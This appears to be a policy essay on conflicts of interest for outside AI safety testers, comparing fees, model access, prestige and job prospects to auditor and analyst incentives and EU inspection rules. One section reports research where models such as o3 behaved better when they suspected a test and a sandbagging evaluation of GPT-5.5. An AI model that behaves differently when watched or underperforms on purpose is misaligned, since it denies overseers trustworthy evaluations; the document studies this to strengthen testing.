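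If someone else chooses the testers, a developer cannot promise anyone the next contract. Tirole makes a similar point about academic journals, where anonymous review means an author and a referee deal with each other only once.

The regulator can also rely less on what one tester says. Cont distinguishes evidence that a supervisor can only hide from evidence that he can fake with the agent's help. In Cont's model, the second kind is no more useful to the principal than an unsupported claim. Embedded testers depend heavily on records that the developer keeps. A regulator should trust those records less than ones the testers made themselves or a second tester has checked.

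### Is an unenforceable ban better than none?

A regulator may still have reason to ban deals it cannot prove. A ban makes a deal more awkward and more frightening even if nobody expects a prosecution, so the developer has to spend more to deliver the same benefit. Baliga and Sjöström's *Contracting with Third Parties* supports the general point that the principal can get what it wants more easily when side contracts are harder to enforce. In Cont's model, a supervisor who cannot prove what he reports is worth hiring only if side benefits lose some of their value on the way to him. Itoh calls it extreme to assume that people always keep their private promises. If a ban persuades a tester that the developer will keep its promise only half the time, a promise worth 10 becomes worth 5.

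I think the objection is right that the regulator may as well have the ban if it burdens honest testers little. But the people most likely to obey an unenforceable ban are those who would have written an honest report without it. The ban may also persuade readers that the problem has been dealt with, so they trust clean reports more and the developer gains more by getting one. And a ban makes only one channel harder to use, while a developer usually has several.

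### When several channels are open

The honesty condition assumed a single channel that could carry any amount. The invented figures below show what changes when there are several channels, each with a limit. One unit is worth as much to the tester as one unit of cash. The channels have limits because, for example, a tester can use only so much computing time, and a fee far above the usual rate would look like a bribe. The last two columns give the most the developer could offer if a regulator closed only that channel.

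| Channel | Most it can carry | Developer's cost per unit | Offer if closed, stake 1,000 | Offer if closed, stake 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 5 | 1 | 16 | 8.6 |
| Access | 3 | 0.1 | 18 | 6.2 |
| Job | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 7.3 |
| Credits | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Prestige | 2 | 0.1 | 19 | 7.0 |

A developer that wants to offer as much as possible uses its cheapest channel first and moves to the next cheapest when that one reaches its limit. It stops when it has spent the whole stake or has no channels left.

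When the developer stands to gain 1,000 from hiding a finding, it fills all five channels, which costs it only 10.7 and gives the tester 21. Banning fees cuts the tester's benefit to 16, because the other channels are already full and can't make up the difference. An expected penalty and reward that total 21 would still keep the tester honest. If the job channel had no limit, it alone could give the tester 2,000.

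This changes how well some of the regulator's other tools work. With an unlimited channel, halving the stake halves the reward that the tester needs. Here, cutting the stake from 1,000 to 500 makes no difference, and the offer shrinks only if the stake falls below 10.7. A second tester can still help, because one report may expose gaps in the other, which raises the expected penalty for hiding evidence.

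With a stake of 2, the developer runs out of money. It spends 0.5 to fill access and prestige, 0.2 to fill credits, and the remaining 1.3 on 2.6 units of job, so it can offer 8.6. A ban on fees changes nothing, because fees are the most expensive channel and the developer was not using them. If the regulator bans jobs instead, the developer spends the 1.3 on 1.3 units of fees, which replace half of the lost benefit, and the offer falls only to 7.3.

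Using the same figures, suppose an unenforceable ban doubles the cost of offering a job. With a stake of 2, the offer falls to 7.3, as it would under a ban that works perfectly. With a stake of 1,000, it stays at 21. Every cost in the table could rise ninetyfold and the developer could still afford to fill every channel. A regulator can therefore rely on making deals more expensive when the developer has little to gain, but has to close channels when the developer has a great deal to gain.

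Banning both fees and jobs lowers the offer to 6 at either stake, a large improvement on 21. The remaining 6 units come from access, credits and prestige, and cost the developer only 0.7. With the small stake, closing access would reduce the offer more than closing any other single channel, but the tester cannot test a model without access.

Real benefits do not add up this neatly. For example, a tester who expects to join the developer next year may care less about prestige. But whatever the figures, a regulator should look for the cheapest channels still open, which may not be the ones that look most like bribes.

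### Why access and prestige can beat cash

In the table, a unit of access costs the developer a tenth of what it is worth to the tester. Laffont and Tirole assumed that a benefit costs the giver more than it is worth to the recipient, and so does Cont. That makes sense for cash, which can only lose value in the transfer, but less sense for something that the developer already has and the tester cannot buy elsewhere.

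The developer has already paid to build the model, so letting one more organisation examine it takes only some staff time and computing power. For the tester, the same access may lead to an important report, new donations and the chance to recruit good researchers. Prestige takes even less to provide, since the developer can name a tester in one sentence of a new model's documents. Early access is also worth more to a tester if its rivals do not have it, and the developer decides how many testers get it.

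A developer can also withdraw access, whereas it cannot easily take back last year's fee. *Non-Monetary Exchange Within Firms and Industry* (1996) argues that firms swap favours instead of paying money partly because favours make it easier to punish people who behave dishonestly. In a corrupt bargain, the "dishonest" party would be the tester who accepted the favour and then published the finding anyway.

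Unlike cash, access and prestige do not look like bribes, even to the people who receive them. A tester that would refuse money can accept deeper access without feeling compromised, because deeper access also improves the test. METR, for example, turns down developers' money but cannot do its work without their cooperation.

The figure of 0.1 may be too low for the deepest access, because a tester inside the company may learn trade secrets or find something embarrassing, and the developer has to count that risk as a cost. If access cost as much per unit as fees, a developer with a stake of 2 would spend its money on other channels, and its offer would fall to 6.2. A developer with a stake of 1,000 would still fill the access channel. The only way to weaken that developer's offer without ending the test would be to let someone else decide who gets access and for how long.

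## Fees and repeat engagements

A tester can earn money from a developer through a fixed fee for one test, a fee whose size depends on the result, or profit on later tests if the developer hires the same tester again. The answers to the four questions differ among these three.

| Payment | Visible | Provable | Tied to the finding | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee for one test | Yes, if the regulator can demand the contract | Yes | No, if the developer pays in full whatever the result | Only if someone else will pay |
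| Fee that depends on the result | Yes, if the regulator can demand the contract | Yes | Yes, by its own terms | Yes |
| Being hired again | Yes | The new contract is, the reason for it is not | Possibly | Partly, since a returning tester knows the systems better |

### Pay that depends on the result

A regulator can easily observe and ban contingent fees, which depend on the test's result. A tester who wants to be able to sue for the fee needs the condition in writing, and the regulator can use that document as proof of the deal. Banning these fees doesn't make the test worse, because a fixed fee can pay for the same work.

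Developers and testers already reject fees that depend on results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on results. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work paid for in that way. More than a hundred people in the field signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tells testers to refuse any "payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings".

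A regulator would still need the power to read the contracts. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with testers, and one clause requires testers to keep the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by that clause could not show its fee arrangements to an outsider without OpenAI's permission.

A developer can also make a fee depend on the result without mentioning the result. It could pay only once it has accepted the report, or pay weekly and end the work when the findings are unfavorable. A ban should therefore require the developer to pay the whole fee in advance, or to deposit it with a third party who releases it on a fixed date.

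The letter's wording is too broad, because a tester that followed it strictly would have to turn down a regulator's reward for adverse findings (the *s* in the honesty condition), which is also a payment contingent on findings. The ban should cover only money from developers. The words "other reward" also cover a developer rehiring a tester because its report was mild, but nobody could enforce this part, since the developer can always give another reason.

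### What an auditor loses with a client

Even a tester paid in full beforehand will want next year's contract if the work is profitable. Auditors are in the same position, and the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo analyzed the consequences in 1981. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her argument step by step in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. DeAngelo assumes that an auditor learns a company's books in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper, and that auditors bid against each other whenever a company changes auditor.

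Suppose an audit costs the auditor 150 in its first year with a client and 100 in the second. A newcomer in the second year would have to charge 150, so the existing auditor can charge just under that and earn almost 50 more than the work costs. Firms bidding for the first year expect this, and competition pushes the first fee down to about 100, which is 50 below cost. Accountants call this low-balling. The winner recovers that loss only if the client stays, so a client that wants a problem left out of the report can threaten to leave.

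The auditor may also lose its other clients if they learn that it hid a problem. Suppose each of them is worth 50 too, an honest report is certain to lose the current client, and a false one has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered and driving all the others away. A firm with four other clients has an expected loss of 20 from a false report, which is less than the 50 it would lose by being honest, so it gains by giving in. A firm with forty others has an expected loss of 200 and does better to report the problem. Because every client is worth the same, their value cancels out, and giving in is more profitable when *pn* is less than 1, where *n* is the number of other clients and *p* is the chance of discovery.

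DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because the profits they expect from other clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. This bond has the same effect as *f*, the expected penalty in the honesty condition, but no regulator has to impose it.

Simunic and Stein objected that the argument was mechanistic and that nobody had shown auditors to learn much in their first year with a client. AI testing probably involves a lot of learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and describes the project as building on earlier joint studies of scheming. Low-balling fits AI testing less well, because developers invite testers and do not usually put the work out to tender. But the dependence can arise without low-balling, as long as the next engagement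 is worth more to the tester than it costs.

### Do auditors go easy on big clients?

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested DeAngelo's idea inside the five largest American accounting firms. No client mattered much to a whole firm, since even the largest made up less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited. But local offices sign the contracts and write the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of the sales its office audited.

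Reynolds and Francis began with 6,747 companies audited by 499 offices in the 1996 financial year, and picked out 2,439 that were making losses or running through cash. The auditor of such a company has to decide whether to issue a going-concern report, a warning that the company may not survive another year. Auditors gave this warning to 224 of them (9.2%). After allowing for each company's financial health, size and later fundraising, Reynolds and Francis found that the companies that mattered most to an office were more likely to get the warning. Those companies also had less freedom to adjust their reported profits through accounting estimates.

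Reynolds and Francis attribute this to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, which grows with the size of the client. They estimate that a suit over a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors would have been for more than the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. Auditors had reason to fear lawsuits, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* shows. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand missed $985 million of overstated earnings at Phar-Mor, a chain of discount drugstores, and a federal jury then found the firm liable to investors.

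The study offers some reassurance about dependence on one client, but it compares large clients with small ones and assumes that auditors report objectively on the small ones, so it could not detect an office that was lenient with all its clients. The threat of lawsuits, which seems to have kept auditors strict, is also weak in AI testing. Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor, but someone harmed by an AI model would find it much harder to show that a tester's report caused the loss.

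Office size also seems to matter. *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2010) studied American companies from 2000 to 2005 and found that larger offices were associated with better audits and higher fees, whatever the size of the national firm. This fits DeAngelo's argument, although a larger office may simply have more expertise.

By her reasoning, Accenture should be the most independent of the AI testers, because it has thousands of clients outside the field. But Faculty, the specialist business that does Accenture's work for Anthropic, is more like a local audit office. A regulator should ask what share of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic, and whether its managers' pay depends on keeping the account.

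### Too few developers

A tester that relies on fees from AI developers cannot build up forty clients. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives seven companies as examples of frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A tester that worked equally for all seven would risk losing the other six if it cheated for one. In DeAngelo's example, honesty would then be more profitable than cheating only if the chance of discovery were above one in six.

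Even that figure is generous, because it assumes that the other six would drop a tester caught hiding a problem. A company with sound accounts wants an auditor whom investors believe, but an AI developer might not mind a lenient tester as long as governments and the public kept accepting the tester's reports. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues similarly warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that testers who depend on continuous demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments that keep their customers happy.

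### Three positions on money

In November 2026 Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the start-up Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI. The first three have different rules on payment.

Apollo generally charges a fair market price for its work. It argues that evaluation should develop as larger, established industries have, and that testers should be paid properly until there is something better than direct payment. It also turns down grants and investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. A regulator could therefore find the money Apollo receives from a developer in its testing contracts, which makes Apollo easier to supervise than its willingness to charge might suggest.

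A regulator would struggle to tell whether a fee matches the market price, because there are so few testers to compare. The comparison is hard even in auditing, where researchers can study thousands of companies. They predict what an audit should cost and treat anything above that as a premium. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) cites earlier work in which premiums persisted when companies changed auditors, which suggests that much of the extra reflects the difficulty of auditing a particular company. The paper then separates the premium that an auditor charges all its clients from the extra it charges on one job, and finds that only the general premium is associated with better audits. So an unusually high fee for one AI test would be poor evidence of either a better test or a bribe, since the model might simply have been hard to test.

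METR takes no money from AI companies, so a developer cannot threaten to cancel its fees. METR says that independent funding has let it pursue the research it finds most promising. However, Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an appeal for donations that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, that their pay was rising steeply, and that fundraising to some degree limited whom it could hire. METR has since raised far more, but if every tester had to rely on donations, donors would decide how much testing took place.

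Transluce's policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows it to take developers' money for evaluations, but it had done no paid evaluations by then. It must disclose when an evaluation was paid for and require the developer to do the same, including when the developer offers the results to a regulator as evidence. It also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. Disclosure lets readers take the payment into account, but it doesn't change the tester's incentive. The permission may have some effect even if unused, because a tester that might want contracts next year has a reason to stay on good terms with developers now.

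### Does refusing money remove the motive?

Even without a fee, METR has reason to want developers to invite it back, because it needs their cooperation to do its work. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, an older post, lists companies' willingness to work with METR and give it access among the factors that would decide how much testing it did. Barnes also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave developers' free model access as an example.

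Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes the same point with a hypothetical tester who writes a favourable report partly because he fears the developer will never ask him back. No question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this.

The arrangement at OpenAI shows that this depends little on fees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work as a pilot, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its length as six weeks. A tester there for so short a time, paid or unpaid, has to write its findings while the developer is deciding whether to continue.

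Refusing developers' money still weakens a tester's motive to please them. If Anthropic stopped working with METR, METR would lose an important research subject but could still pay its staff. A tester that relied on fees from two developers might have to lay off half its staff if it lost one of them. Donors can also supply the bond that a tester with few clients lacks. METR's donors have committed about $71 million, which no developer controls. If they withdrew it on learning that METR had hidden a finding, even a one-in-ten chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of about $7 million.

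### Fee caps

Financial regulators have tried to limit auditors' dependence on clients by capping the share of income an auditor can earn from one client and by forcing companies to change auditors. The European Union's 2014 audit regulation does both for listed companies, banks and insurers, and also bans contingent fees for their audits.

Under the regulation, if one client supplies more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian standard that uses the same figure as a rule of thumb but applies it to each office's fees.

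AI testers funded only by fees could hardly meet such a limit. Seven clients at 15% each come to 105%, so a tester would have to work for all seven developers on Transluce's list, in nearly equal shares. A tester that worked for two could take at most 30% of its income from them and would need donors, governments or other customers for the rest. The limit would be sensible for a tester with mixed funding, which could then survive losing any one developer, though it would not protect the tester against losing access.

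### Rotation

The regulation also requires a company to change its auditor after ten years, and the old auditor may not audit the company again for the next four. Member states may extend the limit to twenty years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to twenty-four if two firms audit it jointly.

In DeAngelo's example, if the company had to change auditors every year, each audit would cost 150, and two years would cost 300 instead of 250, but no auditor would have a later profit to protect. A change every ten years adds only 50 per decade, about 5%, but the auditor still has the next year's work to lose in nine years out of ten. The European limit therefore costs little but does little to reduce this particular pressure.

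Rotation also loses the knowledge that testers gain by staying. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a problem and report it. As an invented example, suppose a new tester finds a given danger half the time and reports 95% of what it finds, while an experienced one finds it 70% of the time but reports only 80% because it wants to be asked back. The public then hears of the danger in 47.5% of cases with the new tester and 56% with the experienced one. If experience raised the chance of finding the danger only to 55%, the experienced tester's figure would fall to 44% and rotation would be better. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much a tester learns by staying.

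*Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, a survey by Bleibtreu and Stefani, finds mixed evidence on compulsory auditor rotation and the related European rules. This is what one would expect if rotation makes auditors both bolder and less well informed.

The loss of knowledge is likely to matter more in AI testing. An embedded tester has to learn a developer's internal tools, monitoring systems and staff habits, and the models change every few months. There are also few testing organisations, so if each developer had to replace its testers every year, the same ones would soon return. A tester that expected to return would still have a reason to please the developer.

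Fixed three-year terms that the developer could neither shorten nor renew would suit this field better. Two testers could serve overlapping terms, starting about eighteen months apart, so that one of them always knew the systems well. The developer should not choose their successors, but a central body that paid the testers could choose them instead.

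## Early and privileged access to models

A central body could choose and pay the testers, but it could not give them a model that only the developer has, so access is the hardest benefit on the list to regulate. Access is testers' main tool, but it can also bring them publications, donations and influence.

A regulator can see which testers had early or privileged access to a model, and contracts and login records would prove it in court. It will rarely be able to show that the access depended on what the tester found. It cannot ban access without banning testing, so it can only control the terms of access.

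### Degrees of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to describe the terms of a tester's access. It separates how far the tester can see into the model, what the developer tells the tester about the model, and how long the tester has.

Testers with the least access wait for the release and use the public version. Safety filters may then hide what the model can do, and any harm may already have begun. Black-box access lets testers send requests to an unreleased model and read its answers. The developer can also share the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible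 next word, and lets testers train it further on data they choose. White-box access gives a full view of the internal calculations. The developer can provide this through an interface while keeping the weights, the numbers that make up the model, on its own servers.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
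|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with written reasoning and helpful-only versions | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, details of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

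The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign. Charnock and colleagues think the code requires at least AL1. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, well short of that minimum. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given outside testers more than 20 business days, or white-box access to a closed model.

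These levels only partly describe the access that embedded testers get. METR's team at Anthropic could question staff and read internal data for eleven weeks, but it never tried the unreleased models. A tester can have deep access to a company and shallow access to its models, so a regulator should set the two separately.

### Shallow access produces mild reports

The depth of a tester's access partly determines what it can find. Many models now notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they deleted passages where o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate at which it secretly did something it should not have done rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to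 18.6%. A tester that can only send prompts cannot edit a model's reasoning, so it would report the 13.2% rate in good faith.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes another case, in which Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if good scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn a skill. The model answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the reassuring correct answers.

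A developer can therefore get a milder report by granting less access, even if the tester is honest and the two have made no deal. Rewarding testers for adverse findings gives them a reason to ask for deeper access, but the developer can still refuse.

OpenAI says it provides reasoning records "where they are needed" to assess deception and similar problems, and OpenAI decides when that is. METR and Apollo have used these records since GPT-5. Apollo proposes that outside testers should get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. A regulator could enforce that fairly easily, since it would have to find out what the internal testers used but not decide what an ideal test requires. However, a developer could limit outside testers' access by keeping its own tests shallow.

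### What a developer can change without saying why

A developer can make access better or worse in at least six ways, and each has a respectable explanation.

| Term | How it can get worse | Innocent explanation | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The model arrives days before release | The model was not ready | The dates |
| Depth | The developer withholds reasoning or internals | A leak could help rivals or attackers | The contract and the access settings |
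| Duration | One week instead of four | Staff have no time to supervise a longer test | The dates |
| Confidentiality | The tester may discuss less of what it saw | Trade secrets | The contract, if it has the power to read it |
| Redaction | The developer removes more of the report | Rivals could use the figures | The gaps, but not what was in them |
| Next invitation | None comes | The new model needs a different specialist | Nothing |

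Many of the explanations developers give for limiting access will be true. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester could use the probabilities behind a model's words to work out parts of its design, and that a tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A long test also has a technical drawback, because the model may change so much in the 20 days before release that the tester has examined a different model from the one on sale.

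Critics worry most about the last row of the table, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 provides no remedy for it. Suppose a tester values next year's access at 10 and expects the developer to invite it back nine times out of ten after a mild report, but six times out of ten after a harsh one. A harsh report then lowers the expected value of that access from 9 to 6. If nobody rewards the tester for adverse findings or penalizes it for hiding them, it gains by softening the report.

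Testers can negotiate rights that protect a harsh report, but these rights do not make up for the access a tester may lose by writing one. In its work with Anthropic, METR kept control of its conclusions and published the terms. Such rights stop a developer from burying a harsh report and let readers see how much the tester was allowed to examine. But they help only once the tester has decided to write the report.

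Published terms would be more useful if they covered every engagement, including those that a developer refused or cut short. A regulator could then see whether a tester's access had shrunk after a harsh report. One such case would prove little because there are so few testers, but the developer would at least have to explain the change publicly.

### Share analysts and company managers

Share analysts are in a similar position, and researchers have studied them for much longer. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy or sell the shares. They learn a good deal from the companies' managers, who also read what the analysts write about them. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) describe access to managers as one of the services that investors value most from analysts. According to Brown, Call and colleagues (2018), investor relations officers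 often control this access. Part of these officers' job is to show the company in a good light.

A manager who dislikes a stock analyst's report can easily punish the analyst. University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) lists some methods: keeping the analyst out of meetings, cancelling appointments, ignoring phone calls and refusing to take questions.

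Outsiders cannot listen to private phone calls between managers and analysts, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for the calls' effects. They assumed that an analyst who hears more from managers will forecast earnings more accurately than others who follow the same company. They compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after about 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002. Analysts who issued favourable recommendations improved more than those who issued unfavourable ones. The evidence is indirect, since an analyst who has just told clients to sell might put less work into the next forecast. But that would not explain why the difference appeared only before a change in the law in 2000.

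Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied a subtler favour that analysts can do for managers. Managers who want to sell their own shares usually have to wait until the company has announced its earnings. They gain if analysts are optimistic just after one announcement, which supports the price while the managers sell, and slightly pessimistic just before the next, so that the company beats the forecast. Ke and Yu looked for analysts who produced this pattern, using 228,904 observations, each covering one analyst's annual forecasts for one company. The data included 7,871 analysts and ran from 1983 to June 2000.

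Analysts who followed the pattern scored about 6.5 points higher than those who did not, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 is the most accurate forecast for that company. This difference is adjusted for experience, timing and several other factors. It was larger at companies whose managers were selling heavily, where the managers had the most to gain.

These analysts also kept their jobs more often. In an average year about 15% of analysts left the database or moved from a large brokerage to a small one, which Ke and Yu counted as being fired. An analyst who followed the pattern at more companies, by one standard deviation, was about one percentage point less likely to be in that group. Ke and Yu could not tell who had left for something better, so the measure is rough.

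Both results held at brokerages that did no investment banking and so had no fees to win from the companies their analysts covered. Critics often blamed biased research on banks' hopes of winning such fees. Access seems to have been enough to bias analysts, and it may be enough to bias a tester like METR that takes no money from developers.

Ke and Yu also argue that managers would not share private information with every friendly analyst, because an analyst gains no advantage from information his rivals also have. Early access to a model is likewise valuable to a tester because few others have it.

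### Regulation Fair Disclosure

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Fair Disclosure, in force since 23 October 2000, forbids companies to give important unpublished information to selected analysts or investors. Managers who want to tell one analyst have to tell the public too. To enforce the rule, the Commission only has to show that managers told some people and not others, not that they were rewarding a favourable report.

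After the regulation took effect, Chen and Matsumoto no longer found that favourable analysts gained more accuracy. Their data cover only about twenty months under the regulation, so they might have missed a small effect. Still, it seems to have made private briefings less useful as a reward.

Managers still had other ways to favour analysts. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) used transcripts of calls from 2002 to 2005. Everyone on a call hears the answers, but managers choose who asks the questions. An analyst can use a question to fill a gap in what he knows, and his rivals may not see why the answer matters. Mayew found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question.

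Analysts who downgraded a company lost access on later calls only if they were not prestigious. If AI developers behave the same way, METR's return to Anthropic after its critical review in May 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen to a little-known tester.

A company's choice of who may ask questions on its earnings calls can also be a warning sign. *Playing Favorites* recounts that Sealed Air let only a few of the eleven analysts who covered it take part in its April 2007 call. *Casting Conference Calls*, the published version of the same research, found that companies which called mostly on optimistic analysts later had more disappointing earnings and more often had to correct their accounts. An investor who bet against those companies and on the others could have earned up to 1.49% a month more than expected. The pattern also appeared in Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The comparison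 suggests that a regulator should ask which testers an AI developer turned away, as well as what the invited testers reported.

The new regulation closed one channel but left open another, the conferences to which brokerages invite companies' managers to meet their investor clients. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) compared analysts whose firms hosted a company with analysts whose firms did not. With the regulation in force, the hosts' analysts made more accurate and timely forecasts, and their recommendation changes moved share prices more, especially in the days after the conference.

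Access to management also helped analysts' careers after their brokerages closed. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management* (2016) found that analysts whom managers had often called on first did better in the job market than colleagues from the same firm. Part of this reflected their skill, which makes it hard to tell a favour from a deserved reward.

### Where the comparison fails

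Showing an unreleased model to everyone would amount to releasing it before anyone had found out whether that was safe. A rule of equal access could therefore apply only among a limited group of testers, and someone would have to decide who belonged to the group. Earnings information is different, because companies can give it to everyone at almost no cost, and investors are better off for having it.

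Analysts also depend less on any one company than testers do. The average analyst in Ke and Yu's data followed about fourteen companies and could still forecast from published accounts if one of them cut off contact. Testers have only a few developers to work with and cannot learn from public sources how an unreleased model behaves.

Researchers could also measure traces of the analysts' favours, because companies announced their earnings every few months and anyone could then see which analyst had been right. AI testing has no regular announcement that shows which tester was right about a model.

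Two parts of the American approach do carry over. A regulator can require a developer to publish the terms on which testers get access, even though it cannot require the developer to publish the model. It can also ban differences in treatment without proving the reason for them. For example, it could require a developer to offer every tester on an approved list the same version, on the same day and for the same number of days. A developer with limited staff could object that it cannot supervise ten testers at once, so the list would have to be short.

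American policy has moved only part of the way towards such a list. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but it provides for the government to work with industry to select "trusted partners" for early access to frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. If companies help choose the partners, early access will still depend partly on staying on good terms with those companies.

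### A legal right to test

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models without the developer's consent, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access for them. It has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

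For a developer with sales of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million, which might be less than it would lose from a delayed launch. But the Commission can also keep a model off the market as an urgent measure if it sees a risk of serious harm and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law, so a developer that refused access to avoid a delay could still have its launch blocked.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which came into force on 10 August, removes most of the developer's freedom to vary the terms of access. Each demand for access has to specify the technical means, the parts of the model and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use. Access can extend to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, and can include everything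 the developer's own employees are allowed to see. The developer must not impose constraints that seriously hinder the evaluation.

The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. Switching off logging would also make it harder for a developer to check what an expert had found and left out, so the developer would have less reason to pay the expert to stay silent.

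The Commission selects the experts through routes that include open calls, a standing list and its own scientific panel. A developer can object that an expert lacks independence, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

The final rules set no minimum length for an evaluation, a gap Uuk had noted in the draft. Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test models both with and without their safeguards. The final rules do not mention versions without safeguards, although access equal to an employee's would often include them.

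Publication may be a larger problem. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the chapter on evaluations does not require the Commission to publish their findings. A developer can no longer redact the report, but the public may read less than it did in METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish summaries, which would solve much of this problem without exposing trade secrets.

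The European Commission may use these powers but does not have to evaluate every new model. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission's *Call for participants* also invited experts to advise it on embedded evaluations, which suggests it is considering longer stays inside companies as well as single tests.

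Even a strong right of access covers only the tests that the Commission orders. An expert who examines a model for the Commission this year may want a place inside the same company next year, and the developer will decide whether to offer one. The rules require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months, but do not limit what the expert may accept afterwards. Uuk proposed a twelve-month ban on jobs and other ties with developers after an appointment. If that ban covered invitations to test, it would remove much of the temptation to please the developer, but it might also deter the few organisations able to do the work, since several of them already work inside the developers they would be examining.

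## Jobs for testing staff

For now, the European Commission's experts can examine a model and then go straight to work for the company that built it, and most other testers can do the same. METR and other testers that refuse developers' money cannot refuse it on behalf of staff who leave, so the person who writes a report can still benefit by taking a job with the developer.

### What the hope of a job is worth

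Hiring a tester meets both conditions for a ban, because payroll records show the hire and the test does not require it. The hope of a job leaves no such record, though, and it comes while the tester is still writing up the test. Even a small chance of a job can be valuable to the tester.

Suppose a tester earns $200,000 a year, and a developer would pay her $500,000. If she would expect to stay for four years, the job is worth an extra $1.2 million to her. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of getting it after a mild report and an 8% chance after a harsh one, the mild report is worth $24,000 more to her in expected pay, even though nobody has promised her anything.

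A regulator could not prove a gap that small from hiring records. To have a good chance of detecting it, the regulator would need to follow about 3,200 people who wrote mild reports and as many who wrote harsh ones, and METR has only a few dozen staff.

The tester might also believe the opposite, that a harsh report would improve her chances of being hired because the developer wants people who can find faults. The prospect of a job would then make her stricter. Economists have debated which belief is closer to the truth since at least the 1990s, mostly for officials who leave a government agency for the industry it regulates, a practice they call the revolving door.

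### When a revolving door helps the public

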